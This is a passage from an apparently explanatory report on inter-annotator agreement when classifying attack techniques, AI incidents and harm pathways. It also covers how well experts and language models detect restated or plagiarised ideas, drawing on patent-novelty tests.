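They agree on 90 pairs, which sounds impressive. But each analyst calls 90% of the pairs different, so if they had distributed those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

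κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. According to MeasuringU's *Frameworks for Classifying UI Problems*, researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can handle missing judgments.

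If each analyst had judged half the pairs to be the same, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The difference matters for harm pathways because most pairs on a long list are obviously different, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the test is reliable. In the example, the analysts agreed on only five of the 15 pairs that at least one of them judged to be the same.

Even rare errors can make a long list unusable. Three hundred descriptions form 44,850 pairs, so an analyst who wrongly matched 1% of them would make about 450 false matches. If those errors were random and the analyst merged all descriptions connected by matches, directly or through other descriptions, most of the list would become a single entry.

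### Labelling attack techniques

Under the taxonomy test, analysts have to agree on which entry a behaviour belongs to. Several recent studies measured such agreement by having people label the ATT&CK techniques in cyberattack reports.

Annotators for *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) labelled the sentences of 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques and ignoring sub-techniques. They compared their labels on a sample and then relabelled 981 sentences with low agreement. After relabelling, the mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and only 65 of them reached the researchers' quality threshold of 0.7.

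Other studies report similar figures. *CTI2TTP* (2026) found agreement of 0.76 on its own collection of reports, before the annotators settled their differences, and 0.74 on the disputed cases from another collection. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.70 for reports about the hacking group APT29. It was 0.65 in a smaller comparison, in which one annotator made 22 annotations and the other 19.

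Some disagreements between annotators in *CTI2TTP* were about techniques that a sentence implied but did not name. For example, a report might describe an attacker keeping access to a computer without describing the method used. Patent law's rule on inherent disclosure could settle many of these cases, because under it an unstated element counts only if the description entails it. Annotators would still need judgment to apply the rule, but they would at least be answering the same question.

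Checking a proposed label may be no easier than choosing one. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers graded 147 proposed ATT&CK labels on a three-point scale from supported to unsupported. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.67. An organisation that used software to propose matches would therefore still need a way to resolve disagreements among its reviewers.

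These studies concern single steps, but disagreements accumulate over a whole pathway. If two analysts have a 75% chance of giving each step the same label, independently of the other steps, they will agree on every step of a six-step pathway only about 18% of the time (0.75<sup>6</sup>). The studies also don't show whether people would agree that a behaviour needs a new entry, because the annotators chose from an existing list.

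### Labelling AI incidents

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a task closer to matching. People and a language model judged whether incident records matched a query about injuries involving autonomous vehicles or a query about AI chatbots. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for the vehicle query and 0.68 for the chatbot query. The average between the model and a person was 0.69 and 0.81, respectively.

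The model's agreement with people was within the range of people's agreement with each other, so the higher averages don't show that it was a better judge. The researchers ran one model once. They also suspected that one human rater had seen the model's answers, because that rater and the model agreed perfectly on the chatbot query.

The comparison also had a fixed query on one side. Someone checking a candidate pathway against a reference set has to interpret two descriptions and decide which differences matter, so there is more room for disagreement.

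People may agree about a harm more easily than about how it happened. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked their agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for the failure that caused it.

That result matters because some AI incident taxonomies classify why an incident occurred and others classify what harm it caused, a distinction made in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The AI Incident Database hosts both kinds. Most tests of novelty require analysts to identify how the harm came about, and two analysts could disagree about that even if they agree that a fraud caused financial loss.

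*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used votes from three models to sort incidents into 20 entries or mark them out of scope. The researchers caution that their counts of social harms such as discrimination rest on weaker measurement than their counts of security flaws. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so three matching votes are weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

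#### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second annotator sorted 20 incidents into six classes of failure. They agreed on all 20 (a kappa of 1.00), even though the second annotator had flagged four as ambiguous. The author calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

Agreement on 20 incidents in a row is decent evidence, but the sample is small. Two people who disagree about 14% of such incidents in the long run would still agree on 20 in a row about one time in twenty (0.86<sup>20</sup>). Given the 21% chance agreement in this study, their kappa would be about 0.82. A second annotator who had never seen the author's classes might also agree less if the incidents came from a different source.

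### Broad categories and fine ones

The clearest evidence that agreement falls as categories become finer comes from a study of the User Action Framework, summarised by MeasuringU, in which ten usability experts classified 15 problems. Classifying a problem can take up to six decisions, each narrowing the description further. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.978 for the first decision, 0.972 for the second, then 0.783, 0.762, 0.719 and finally 0.299. Fifteen problems are too few for precise estimates, but the fall at the last level is very large.

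Automated tools that extract ATT&CK techniques from reports make similar mistakes. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) found that in one third of their misclassifications, the tools confused techniques with similar meanings. About 79% of those confusions were between techniques with the same tactic, so at least a quarter of all the misclassifications would disappear if the tools only had to identify the tactic (0.333 × 0.792 ≈ 0.26).

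People can still disagree when there are only a few categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), also in the table, engineers refined their rulebook by discussing disagreements on a pilot sample. They then sorted failures of an AI service by cause and labeled 31 of them a second time.

| Study | Choices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Match or no match | 0.56 and 0.68 between people |
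| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 4 causes of failure | 0.89 |
| MeasuringU, on a widely used set of design principles | 10 principles | 0.325 |
| *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* | 211 techniques | 0.68 |

People choosing between two answers agreed no better than people choosing among 211 techniques. The studies used different material and procedures, so the table can't show how the number of choices alone affects agreement.

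The third row supports a firmer conclusion. Nine of the ten experts who had used the User Action Framework later classified the same 15 problems by the ten principles, and their kappa was much lower than the framework's overall 0.583. The framework leads people through a series of explicit decisions, while the principles are general design advice and their categories overlap. A test for harm pathways would probably be more reliable if it also consisted of a series of specific questions, such as whether calling the director back would stop the fraud.

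An editor could get nearly everyone to agree by sorting all pathways into "fraud", "violence" and "other", but the list would then be useless for choosing defences. A better compromise is to report counts at the level where people agree and keep the finer distinctions as notes beside each entry.

### Searching for the source of an idea

An analyst who calls a pathway new also claims to have found no earlier description of it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, studied the same kind of claim about research written by language models. They asked 13 experts to assume the research was plagiarised and to look for its sources.

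The experts assessed 50 documents. Thirty-six were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document by how closely its method matched earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to check every score of 4 or 5. The table shows the scores after those checks.

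| Score | Overlap with earlier work | Documents | Checked by a source author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match to a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

Source authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24% of the total. Including the six documents whose source authors did not reply raises the figure to 36%.

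In patent terms, a score of 5 is close to anticipation, except that it allows two sources instead of one. A score of 4 is closer to obviousness. Seven confirmed documents were restatements under a rule close to anticipation, and 12 were restatements if combinations also counted.

The table also gives a rough measure of disagreement. Only documents that first scored 4 or 5 went to source authors, who checked 18 scores and lowered six of them to 3 or 2. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to presume plagiarism may have biased them towards high scores. Source authors know their own work best, but they may also be biased because they have an interest in whether others credit them.

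Nobody checked the low scores in the same way, and an expert who missed a source would have scored a copy as original. Gupta and Pruthi therefore consider their figures a lower bound.

#### The effect of the instructions

The experts' instructions seem to have mattered a great deal. In one published example, experts in the original study assessed the novelty and feasibility of a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers, without noticing that it copied an existing paper. An expert whom Gupta and Pruthi had told to look for copying found the paper, and its authors confirmed the match. The proposal used the same method but renamed its parts, for instance calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

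Different experts took part in the two studies, so this was not a controlled comparison. A cautious organisation could still give each candidate pathway to two analysts, one to argue that it is new and one to look for its source. The first might counteract the hindsight bias that Mandel found, and the second the effect of unfamiliar wording.

### Language models as novelty examiners

Language models can compare a candidate with far more documents than a person can. Gupta and Pruthi tested two models from 2024 on 480 proposals that they had deliberately had a model copy from published papers. The models had to recognise the copying under three conditions:

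| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a tool for searching papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o wrote the copies, which may explain its advantage in the last row. Both models recognised most copies when given the source but missed many when they had to search for it, so the search was the main difficulty. Two other tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

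Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often the models would wrongly call an original idea a restatement.

Patent examination provides examples of claims judged new and claims judged not new. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) gave models patent claims and the earlier documents that examiners had cited. Models that generate text predicted novelty reasonably accurately and gave useful explanations, while models that only output a category struggled.

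*Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) breaks the task into smaller parts, much as an examiner does under the anticipation test. Its dataset contains 3,658 patent claims and the passages that European examiners matched to each feature. Models split a claim into features, check each one against the closest earlier document, and combine the results. The same procedure would work for harm pathways, and a critic could see from its output which element the model had matched wrongly.

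Both datasets use an examiner's decision as the right answer, so the models learn to agree with patent examiners. The datasets also supply a relevant earlier document, so they mostly test how well a model compares an application with it.

*Novel or Not?* (2026) also tests the search, which remains difficult for current models. Claude Opus 5, in its strongest setting, did best among the models tested, but its final selection included only 32.4% of the earlier documents it should have cited. A model that the researchers had trained to search and reason found more of the relevant documents than some far larger models. A model could also reach the correct final decision without an equally good search.

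If an analyst's search finds the relevant earlier description 30% of the time, and the analyst then recognises the match 90% of the time, they will catch 27% of restatements. Perfect judgment would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the search's success rate would raise it to 54%. A team with a large, scattered reference set may therefore prevent more false claims of novelty by improving its search than by making its matching rule more precise.
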